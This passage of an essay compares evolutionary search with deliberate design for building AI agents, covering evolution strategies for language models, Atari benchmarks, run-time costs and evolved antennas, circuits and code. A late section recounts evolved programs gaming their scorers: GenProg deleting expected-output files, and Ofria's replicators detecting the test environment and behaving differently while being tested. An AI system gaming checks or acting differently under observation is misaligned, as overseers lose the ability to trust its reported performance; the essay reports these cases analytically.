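apart from logarithmic factors, for *S* states, *A* actions and *T* steps in total. The best that any method can achieve, with or without a model, is smaller by a factor of only √*H*. Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji removed that factor in 2020 with another model-free algorithm.

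These results are consistent if the saving in trials comes from the structure a model assumes. In an arbitrary table, learning about one state gives the agent no information about the others, so it has to visit them all with or without a model. In a linear system or a set of nearly separate variables, the agent can use one observation to improve its predictions about many states. These theorems all concern a single task, but a model can also save trials on a new task, such as when someone later moves the exit of the maze.

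### Thirty candidates and billions of parameters

For years, noise in evolution strategies kept researchers from using them on large networks. Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more candidates for networks with at most a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned every parameter in language models of up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per step.

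Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use gradients. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

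Each method could evaluate the same number of answers. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters went from 31% correct to 67% with evolution strategies, while the best of the other methods reached 55%. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies but reached at most 0.5% with reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies usually matched the final performance of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many evaluations. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every model with evolution strategies, but tuned the other methods separately for each model.

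The noise formula correctly predicted how far updates stray in these models. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated that a model with seven billion parameters moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit it moves in the useful one. But the formula doesn't measure how much reward the model loses by straying, and the irrelevant movement is harmless if it leaves the reward unchanged.

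Dailey and colleagues estimated this loss by assuming that the reward curves downwards around the current parameters. If *Q* describes the curvature, the expected gain from one step is roughly

$$\alpha c\,\lVert g\rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$$

where *c* is between 0 and 1 and measures how clearly the scores reflect the gradient. The second term is the cost of the noise, and tr(*Q*) is the total curvature over all directions. The number of parameters doesn't appear. A billion extra parameters cost nothing if changing them barely affects the reward. More candidates reduce only the second term, so they stop helping once it is small. In tests on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 candidates.

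The search can also make progress when every candidate is worse than the current model. In one experiment, researchers tuned a Qwen model on 800 Sudoku puzzles. The share of candidates that beat the current model fell to zero partway through, but the model kept improving. Random shifts in billions of dimensions are nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every candidate's score by a similar amount. Comparing each candidate's score with the group's mean removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to direction.

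The combined update avoids most of the loss because averaging makes the update shorter. By the formula, with the settings Dailey and colleagues used, noise in the combined update causes 1/120 of the loss that a typical candidate suffers. If the candidates score 12 points below the current model, the update loses about a tenth of a point to noise, which the gain from moving in a good direction can easily exceed.

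Smaller shifts produced some candidates that beat the current model, but training went much more slowly because jagged variation in the scores hid the differences between directions. Moving toward only the best of the 30 candidates, with the step scaled down to the size of a normal update, worked less well than averaging all of them. This differs greatly from natural selection, which normally requires some offspring to outperform the others and survive.

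### Why so many directions are harmless

Qiu and colleagues suggested that their small population was enough because tuning a language model is simpler than its number of parameters implies. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had shown that adjusting a small number of coordinates, each controlling a combination of many parameters, can work as well as adjusting every parameter separately. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, extended this idea by proposing that a few steep directions account for most of the improvement, and that the number of these directions doesn't grow in proportion to model size. As this predicts, small populations kept finding improvements in models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But the researchers inferred the steep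 directions from how training behaved and did not measure the full curvature.

Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola reached a compatible conclusion in *Neural Thickets* (2026), which describes good solutions to many tasks as densely packed around the weights of a pretrained model. They also cite a study by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

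If this explanation is right, a small population is enough because pretraining has already used gradient descent on an enormous amount of text to bring the model close to many good solutions. Evolution strategies only have to make the final adjustment. Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch with evolution strategies in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), but they say this was feasible only with very large populations. Qiu's results are therefore weak evidence about how many trials it would take to evolve a capable agent from nothing.

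### What the follow-ups found

Later researchers disagree about whether 30 is special. Yunpeng Ba and colleagues tested different population sizes on school mathematics problems in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). A model with half a billion parameters improved steadily with 32 or 64 candidates, but got worse later in training with 8 or 16. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were less sensitive to population size, although the noise formula alone would suggest they would be more sensitive.

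Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with only two candidates by not normalising the scores. With two candidates, normalising always turns unequal scores into +1 and −1, even if they differ by a single lucky answer, so chance can move the model as far as a real improvement would. They argue that some failures blamed on small populations come from how the method handles the reward, though they don't claim that two candidates are always enough.

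*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues the opposite, that direct search over all of a language model's parameters is unstable because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly useless. It proposes searching a much smaller space that still contains directions relevant to the task. Dailey and colleagues accept the same geometry, which is correct, but argue that the wasted movement is usually harmless. Someone who restricts the space also has to decide which directions are relevant, which brings some design back into the search.

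The wasted movement can do some harm to abilities that the reward doesn't test. Hoy and colleagues tuned a Qwen model with four billion parameters on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. During the first task, evolution strategies moved the model a distance of 87.3, close to the 86.8 expected from pure random drift, while GRPO moved it 1.0. After all four tasks, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but had risen slightly with GRPO. Liang and colleagues also found that performance on the trained task can rise and then decline, which they attribute to drift building up in the directions that matter only a little.

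Hoy and colleagues' settings also cast doubt on how widely the claim about sample efficiency applies. In separate training on Countdown, evolution strategies reached 75.1% accuracy after 100 steps and GRPO reached 74.5%. Evolution strategies tested 30 candidates on 200 questions at each step, for a total of 600,000 answers, which is 15 times the roughly 40,000 that GRPO used. This doesn't directly refute Qiu's result, because Hoy and colleagues weren't trying to minimize the number of answers, but it shows that the comparison depends a great deal on the settings.

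Qiu's lab has since tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured how often at least one of several answers is correct. On school mathematics problems, evolution strategies typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two answers per question and did better with more. Models trained with evolution strategies seem to keep a wider range of solutions, which helps when a program can check many attempts and pick out a correct one. This reduces the number of trials needed to use the model, but not to train it.

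### Two hours of Atari

Games provide a more direct comparison between agents that learn a model and agents that don't. The model-free program that made Atari games a standard test in 2015 played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. A later benchmark, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play per game. Researchers usually report scores on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%.

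The first results seemed to show a clear advantage for models, but that advantage came largely from getting more out of each observation, which doesn't require predictions. In 2019 Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict the next frames of a game and trains its policy inside those predictions. It beat the model-free agents they compared it with on most games. Later that year, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues showed that an existing model-free agent could do better than SimPLe if it learned more often from its stored experience. Stored experience is itself a limited kind of model, accurate only about what the agent has already tried.

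Since then, the highest average score has passed from an agent that plans with a learned model to a model-free one and back. EfficientZero (2021), a descendant of MuZero that plans with a learned model, averaged 194% of the human score across the games, with a median of 109%. BBF (2023), which is model-free, raised the average to 225%, but its median was 92%. EfficientZero V2 (2024), which again plans with a learned model, reached 243% and 129%. BBF also trains its network to predict its own future internal states, but it never plans with these predictions, so they help only by improving how the network represents the game. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that learning to predict saves trials than that planning with the predictions does.

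Danijar Hafner and colleagues built the Dreamer agents, which train a policy on sequences imagined with the latent-dynamics models described earlier. DreamerV3, which appeared in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025, scored below EfficientZero on Atari 100k, but the same settings worked on more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples. This takes a long series of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe, and even with a learned model the agent needed tens of millions of actions to learn it.

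Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts. It learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and improved its policy inside that model. Its trial count is zero only if the human play is left out. The same problem arises when comparing a tuned language model with an agent that starts from nothing. A fair count has to include the data each agent starts with, and published counts rarely include it.

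### How a model's errors accumulate

A learned model saves trials only if its predictions are good enough to replace them, and small errors add up when the agent feeds each prediction back in to make the next. Suppose a model of a rolling ball adds an error of ε at every step, and the ball's motion multiplies any existing error by *L*. After *T* steps the error can be as large as

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{T-1})$$

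If the model adds an error of one centimetre per step and *L* = 1, its prediction can be off by 20 centimetres after 20 steps. If the ball is rolling along a ridge and *L* is 1.2, the error can reach nearly 1.9 metres. In a valley, where *L* might be 0.8, the error never exceeds five centimetres, because the ball tends to roll back towards the bottom from wherever the model predicted it would be. So whether a model is accurate enough to be useful depends on the task.

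In worlds with discrete states, a model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets 50 in a row right only about 60% of the time. It may do worse in practice, because it was trained on real states but has to predict from its own mistaken ones, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Planning adds another problem because it favours actions whose results the model overestimates. The controllers that Ha and Schmidhuber evolved in their learned model of Doom exploited errors of this kind, as did the planner that Liu and colleagues studied.

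Designed models can avoid some of this by getting the basic rules right, but they can also make a mistake permanent. If a faulty sensor once causes the robot with ten doors to record the right key as wrong, it will never try that key again, whereas the robot that makes random changes eventually will.

The usual remedy is to rely on the model only for short sequences. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Michael Janner and colleagues started imagined sequences from states the agent had actually visited and often made them only one step long. On a simulated four-legged robot, their agent performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free agent did after three million. Dreamer imagines 15 steps at a time and uses a learned estimate of value beyond that. Shorter imagined sequences make the agent depend more on that estimate, which is the same kind of quantity that Q-learning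 adjusts without a model.

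## What the finished agent costs to run

Developers train an agent once but may run it billions of times, so an agent that was cheap to find can still be a bad bargain if it is slow. The other efficiency claim made for design is about run-time efficiency, which is how much computation the finished agent needs per decision. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that search does badly on this measure. He imagined two teams looking for an algorithm that can learn as well as a person. One runs a huge automated search, while the other tries to work out which data structures, operations and learning rules the job needs. If both teams arrive at the same algorithm, he expected the second team's version to run faster, possibly by orders of magnitude. (His other arguments concern whether the first team would find a learner at all.)

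### One set of instructions for every network

Byrnes points out that if two identical computers run trained networks with the same architecture, their processors do almost exactly the same thing at every moment, even if one network predicts English words and the other predicts the pixels of an image. They use the same number of cores, copy blocks of the same size between the same kinds of memory, and multiply the contents of the same registers. Apart from a few instructions, such as the one that sets negative values to zero, only the numbers in the registers differ.

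Suppose one computer calculates a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and the other sorts a list. Their processors do very different things. One might use four cores and the other only one, or one might use the graphics chip and the other the main processor.

Byrnes thinks this difference comes from how people built the programs, and that the two networks may be doing jobs as different as transforming and sorting. People wrote separate source code for the transform and the sort, so the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, produced a suitable strategy for each. For the networks, people wrote one program that runs any network of that shape. The compiler has no access to what the weights compute, so it produced one strategy that has to work for all possible weights.

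Byrnes supports this with two examples. In the first, a programmer makes the transform and the sort use the same instructions by having both computers simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any algorithm by making small changes to a tape. Both computers would still get the right answers, but they would probably take many orders of magnitude longer. In the second, he imagines a "superintelligent compiler" that recognises that a network's three trillion weights imitate random-access memory in a very roundabout way. It rewrites the network to use the chip's real memory, which makes it run a billion times faster. Byrnes didn't expect anyone to have such a compiler before human-level AI.

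A search over a space that contains every algorithm, such as the space of large recurrent networks, may find the right algorithm in a wasteful form. If an agent needs to sort lists and its programmers didn't foresee this, training has to build a sorting method out of matrix multiplications, because those are most of what the network does. Byrnes says this matters more if a capable agent needs several very different parts, as he believes it does, because the part that fits the network worst could slow down all the others.

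### Sorting a thousand numbers

Merge sort, described earlier, needs about 1,000 × log₂ 1,000, or 10,000, comparisons to sort 1,000 numbers. A language model with a billion parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that it produces. If each number takes one token, writing out the sorted list takes

$$2 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{12}$$

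operations. That is two trillion, or 200 million times as many as the sort needs, and it doesn't include reading the list. The model might also get the order wrong.

The difference in time is much smaller, because AI chips are very fast at matrix multiplication. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google AI chip that can do 197 trillion such operations per second and read 820 gigabytes per second from memory. The arithmetic alone would take about 10 milliseconds. But at two bytes per parameter, the chip has to read two gigabytes of weights for every token, which brings the total to about 2.4 seconds. An ordinary processor sorts 1,000 numbers in a few tens of microseconds, so the model is tens of thousands of times slower. If the chip sorted many lists at once, using each reading of the weights for all of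 them, the model could in principle be only a few hundred times slower. The chip also costs more than the processor.

Much of the remaining waste comes from using a large general-purpose model for a small job. A number's place in the sorted list depends only on how many of the others are smaller. A network could find that count by comparing every number with every other, much as a transformer's attention layers compare pieces of text. That takes a million comparisons, 100 times as many as merge sort, but a chip can do them in parallel. Training therefore doesn't have to produce anything nearly as wasteful as a simulated Turing machine.

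A commenter on Byrnes's essay made a more general version of this objection. Developers can choose an architecture that suits the most efficient hardware, and the model can then learn during training to use the operations that hardware does well. For any two algorithms, the overhead can be kept to a factor of two at most, because a chip can hold a circuit for each and leave one idle. The commenter expected the overhead to be well under tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about.

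Byrnes replied with the example of tree search, which has to query a model repeatedly, keep track of its place, and go back to update earlier results. He thought an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, could do this only by something like emulating a Turing machine. Developers could switch to an architecture that suits tree search, but then they would have designed that part of the agent themselves. Neither of them had measured the overhead of the emulation.

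Its size depends on how much of an agent's work suits matrix multiplication. One example from Byrnes that suits it very well is updating a certain kind of Hopfield network, a memory that recalls a whole pattern from part of it. This update is mathematically the same as transformer attention. Recognising an object or finding a relevant passage also involves comparing long lists of numbers. Sorting, counting and looking up an exact address fit much less well, and an agent that manages a company's accounts has to do these often.

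### Paying for planning once

A designed agent can also need a lot of computation to run, especially if it plans. Suppose a robot considers 300 possible plans before each move, and each plan is ten steps long. It has to run its world model 3,000 times per decision, whereas a trained policy runs once. If developers record 100,000 of the planner's decisions and train a policy to imitate them, the recording takes 300 million runs of the world model. If we ignore the computation used for training and assume a run of each network takes the same amount, the policy needs to make about 100,000 decisions to save as much computation as the recording used.

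The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge calls this amortising planning. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), he argues that developers use agents without a separate planner, world model and goal because such agents need much less computation to run. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (2021) reports that on difficult locomotion tasks, researchers could replace a planner with a trained policy without losing performance.

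The drawback, as with the maze robot whose exit moved, is poor performance when the goal changes. A policy trained only on reward may also never learn facts that didn't affect that reward, so nobody can recover them from the policy when the goal changes. Millidge's earlier essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* adds that a policy is limited by how well its network generalises beyond its training data, while a planner with an accurate model can do better on an unfamiliar problem by planning for longer.

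Language models reduce this trade-off because they take the goal as part of their input. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that these models can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, which covers most goals that people have. Many models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning, which Millidge regards as a basic form of planning, brings back some of the run-time computation that training had removed.

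Millidge's argument is a good reply to the claim that design always makes agents efficient to run, but it only partly answers Byrnes. Byrnes compares two versions of the same algorithm, while Millidge compares two different ways of choosing actions. Designers can also amortise planning, as LeCun does with his agent's fast mode.

### Networks that write and run code

A language model that can run programs can sort a list by writing and running a short program instead of doing the sorting in its weights. For a model with a billion parameters, writing 100 tokens of code takes about 200 billion operations, a tenth of what it takes to write out the sorted list, and the agent can use the same program on the next list. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives sorting as an example of a job that is far more expensive to do by generating tokens than by running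 an algorithm. The company's agents come with ready-made scripts, including one that extracts the fields from a PDF form without the model reading either the form or the script.

Code can also take over part of the decision. Language models playing chess often lose by making illegal moves, which accounted for 78% of one Google model's losses in a recent competition. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write programs that check its moves, with a tree search choosing which version to improve next. The checkers prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 games. Across 16 two-player games, the small model with its checker won 56% of its matches against the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

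Lou and colleagues then removed the language model from play by searching for Python programs that choose every move in 16 one-player games. The search took an average of 89 rounds of revision per game. The finished programs had an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and 0.635 for the same model without it. Testing the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning still scored higher than the programs in five games and lower in only three, and each program plays just one game. The researchers didn't attempt this for two-player games, where a good player often has to search through the opponent's possible replies during the game.

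These programs came from search, but they don't have the defect Byrnes described because they are ordinary code. Python's interpreter and libraries can run a sort directly as a sort. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes conceded that an automated search over assembly code, the lowest-level code people write, would solve the problem, but he didn't think it was feasible. Language models have since made search over higher-level code feasible, at least for small programs, because they propose changes that are likely to work. They learned to do this from human-written code, so the search starts with a great deal of human design.

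Longer searches don't necessarily produce more bloated code. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), increasing a search from 45 language model calls to 200 raised the reward from 66.6 to 143.6 and shortened the program from 80 lines to 59, though a shorter program isn't always faster.

Some jobs need code that takes little compute to run. An operating system, for example, can't wait for a language model each time it decides how fast to send data over a network. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for rules that make this decision, and found some that can run inside the Linux kernel. They also found rules for choosing which web pages a server should keep in fast storage, and these beat established methods on standard records of web traffic.

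A coding agent may not need much search if it can read the rules of its environment. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of simulated environments and had it write programs to act in them. The programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and once finished they ran without the language model. This approach is closer to design than to search, and it depends on someone having already written down the environment's rules.

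### Searching for speed

In Byrnes's example, the search scores agents only on how well they do the task, so it doesn't penalize wasted computation. Developers can include running time in the score, as Gorantala and colleagues did when they used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, to speed up calculations on encrypted data. Such calculations let a company process data without being able to read it, but they can take thousands of times more computation than ordinary ones.

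The search worked on kernels, small programs that carry out heavy calculations on a chip. The scorer rejected any version that failed its tests and ranked the rest by speed on real hardware. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve made one key operation 2.5 times faster than the best expert-written code, and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times faster.

Most of the largest gain came from three changes that the existing compiler had missed. The search rearranged a loop so that the chip reused values instead of loading them again, which cut the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8. It then split a block of data in two so that the chip could load one part while working on the other, which cut the time to 6.3. Finally, it removed an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which cut the time to about 3.5, or roughly 4 for the whole operation.

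This is a small part of what the superintelligent compiler would do. However, AlphaEvolve started from well-optimised code that people had written, and its instructions described the chip and suggested where to look for improvements. It changed how the code ran but kept the algorithm, and a programmer reviewed the result. Turning the weights of a large network into an efficient program is much harder.

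The score also has to measure the right thing. When the researchers evolved only the polynomial multiplication step, the whole calculation got no faster, so they started timing the full operation instead. Early tests left out some of the values a program had to handle, and the researchers had to extend the tests to stop the search from exploiting the gap.

### The claim in 2026

Byrnes's description of the hardware still holds for trained networks. Two language models with the same architecture run almost the same instructions, whatever they have learned. Many large models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but their computation is still mostly matrix multiplication. If a network has learned an inefficient form of memory, no compiler can identify it from the weights and replace it with the computer's own memory.

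The best evidence that the waste matters is how much work, including memory, developers now move out of the weights. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of notes in its context makes 100,000 comparisons per token in every attention layer. A program can read a fact directly from the place where it is stored. Anthropic's agents therefore start with only the name and a short description of each skill, and open the full files when they need them. But an agent still has to run its network to decide which file to open or which program to write, and any inefficient routine inside the network runs again with each token.

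The more general claim, that search produces wasteful agents, has not held up well. It depends on searching over networks and ignoring running time, and developers can now avoid both for small, well-defined jobs. For agents that must handle almost anything, developers still rely on large networks, and nobody has a designed alternative of similar ability to compare them with. Byrnes's estimate of several orders of magnitude is therefore still a guess for such agents. The sorting example makes it plausible for exact bookkeeping, but it is much less plausible for recognising objects or understanding text, where a good designer might choose something close to matrix multiplication.

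## Solutions that work and that their designers cannot explain

Supporters of evolutionary search argue that it can find solutions people would never have designed, because nobody has to understand a candidate before testing it. This claim mixes three kinds of result. Some results surprise the designers but make sense once they study them. Others work through a mechanism that nobody has identified. Still others score well only because of an accident in the test, without solving the problem.

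### An antenna that no engineer drew

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites whose antennas came from an evolutionary search. The antenna needed both a wide beam and a wide band of frequencies. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2004) singled out this combination as especially challenging in *Evolutionary design of an X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission*.

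Hornby, Lohn and Linden ran two searches. One evolved a branching set of instructions for building an antenna, and the other evolved a plain list of numbers describing its shape. The team built the best antenna from each search, and both outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The spacecraft's orbit then changed, so the antenna had to meet new requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the searches needed only small changes, mostly to the scoring. Within a month the team had designed, built and tested two new antennas, and one became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

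The antenna looks like a badly bent paper clip, but engineers can use the ordinary equations of electromagnetism to predict how strongly it transmits in each direction, then check the prediction by measuring a prototype. They can therefore explain what the antenna does, though they can't give a reason for each bend.

Researchers can sometimes explain why evolution produced a solution they didn't expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who run evolution on computers. In one, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the opposite wheel, which steers the robot towards the light. Some of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops. Watson and Ficici worked out that few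 settings produce the textbook solution, because it needs a delicate balance between the wheels, while a very large range of settings produces spinning. Spinning also kept working at higher speeds and coped better with small differences between robots.

### A circuit that used cells it wasn't connected to

Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes an experiment from the mid-1990s that was much harder to explain. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of a block of 100 cells, each of which could connect directly only to its four neighbours.

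The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no parts outside the chip and no clock to time the waves, which would have made the task easy. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string survived unchanged into the next generation, and the others came from high-ranking parents, with a few random bits changed. In the first generation, the best circuit produced 5 volts regardless of the input. After 220 generations, the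 best one mostly copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the output was clean. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. On a diagram, he removed every cell that had no path to the output, which left about half of them. He also had a program fix cells at constant values, one after another, and keep each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary, including some he had removed from the diagram. Fixing one of those disrupted the circuit badly. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

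Thompson reported a milder result than the claim, often repeated, that the circuit worked only on the chip where it evolved. He didn't try another chip, but he moved the final population to a different block of the same one. The circuit that had been best scored about 7% lower there, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. Lehman and colleagues come close to the stronger claim, writing that the circuit exploited the peculiarities of one chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

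The circuit worked across the roughly 10°C range of temperatures it had experienced while evolving. It began to falter at 43°C, when Thompson put a light bulb beside the chip, and at 23.5°C, when he opened the windows on a cool evening. He expected problems on other chips, and planned to evolve future circuits on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures.

Thompson explained why no engineer would have designed such a circuit. Engineers keep a design understandable by dividing it into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other. For instance, they use logic gates only as switches, although a gate is a group of transistors that can do other things. His search had no such restrictions, and he thought the resulting circuit used much less silicon than a human design would need. But without an explanation of how it worked, he could learn where it would fail only by testing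 it.

An unknown mechanism can also depend on something outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a network of transistors that evolved to pick up radio waves from a nearby PC. Such a circuit can pass every test in the laboratory and then stop working when someone moves the PC.

### Passing a test by deleting the answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. A user supplies tests, and GenProg produces variants of the faulty program and favours those that pass more tests. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the tests compared each variant's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One variant had deleted the text files, which left the scorer with nothing to compare, so it gave perfect marks to that variant and all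 the others.

In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort a list. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no elements out of order.

These results were easy to explain once someone looked at them, and researchers could usually fix the scorer. Charles Ofria had more trouble when he tried to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then rose anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

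Ofria then varied the test inputs to match the normal environment. Programs evolved that chose at random whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then copy themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the experiment and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

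Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection is good evidence that scorers fail in ways their designers don't foresee, but it can't show how often this happens.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Thompson's search changed bits at random. In an evolutionary coding agent, a language model proposes the changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up encrypted calculations, on 67 mathematical problems. Its loop works like this:

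1. A user supplies a simple starting program, some advice in words, and an evaluator, which is a program that gives each candidate a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
3. A language model reads these programs and the advice, and writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs each new program for a fixed time and scores the result.
5. The new programs that score well become material for later rounds, and the loop returns to step 2.

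In most of the experiments, each evolved program was a search procedure that had perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of objects with little compute. The final object often came from a chain of these procedures, which can be hard to interpret, but mathematicians could still study the object. In another mode, a program had to solve the problem at any size, and the evaluator averaged its scores over many sizes, which favoured general formulas.

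AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several, but sometimes it fell short. One success concerned a grid of *p* × *p* × *p* points, where *p* is a prime number and a line that leaves one side comes back in on the opposite side. The problem is to find the smallest set of points that contains a full line in every direction. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most

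$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

points, slightly improving on the previous bound. For *p* = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved that the construction works, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check.

In the four-dimensional version, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also found that the construction was close to one in an existing paper, which nobody had given to AlphaEvolve.

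The results depended heavily on what people already knew. On a related two-dimensional problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets much larger than the best known ones. Once Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, it immediately found better sets and eventually matched that size. It also always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably isn't the right tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

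Later work has made this kind of search cheap. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to put as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. For three grid sizes, the search found arrangements that reached the known upper limit, which settled the answer for the first time. One of them fits 116 ones into an 11 by 21 grid. The paper also gives lower bounds for 41 other sizes, at a cost of less than $30 each. On seven sizes whose answers were already known, the method reached the right number on only four.

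Bhan and colleagues published seven of the evolved programs, and all of them can be understood. Two mostly print a finished grid, two shift a pattern in a regular way, and three repeatedly remove some 1s and put back as many as the rules allow. Bhan and colleagues also mention that DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to improve lower bounds on seven Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network can be before some pattern becomes unavoidable.

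### What the changes consist of

A high final score doesn't show how a coding agent reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program from 121 runs of four such agents on six mathematical problems and ten programming contests. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

A language model sorted the changes into nine kinds: adjusting a constant, refining a routine, replacing a core algorithm, adding a component, speeding up the code, fixing a bug, deleting something, tidying the code, and adding or removing an outside library. Many changes were of several kinds. One of the researchers labelled 200 changes without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched completely for about three quarters of them.

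Adjusting constants was the most common kind of change. Changes of library were the most likely to raise the score, with odds of improvement 3.58 times as high as for other changes, followed by speed-ups (1.61) and new core algorithms (1.55). Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the gains come from a few kinds of change that are rare in the search. The figure for libraries is the least reliable, because it rests on 104 changes and this was the only label on which the model and the researcher did not agree well. The odds also measure how often a change helps, not how much. Adjusting constants was more common among the changes that set a new best score than among changes in general, so it had some use too.

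The searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines of code restored lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. In one run, a constant called the cooling rate went from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back, then repeated the cycle. According to an appendix, the 30% includes lines that differed only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing, so the share of lines restored exactly may be lower. Repetition increased during 118 of the 121 runs.

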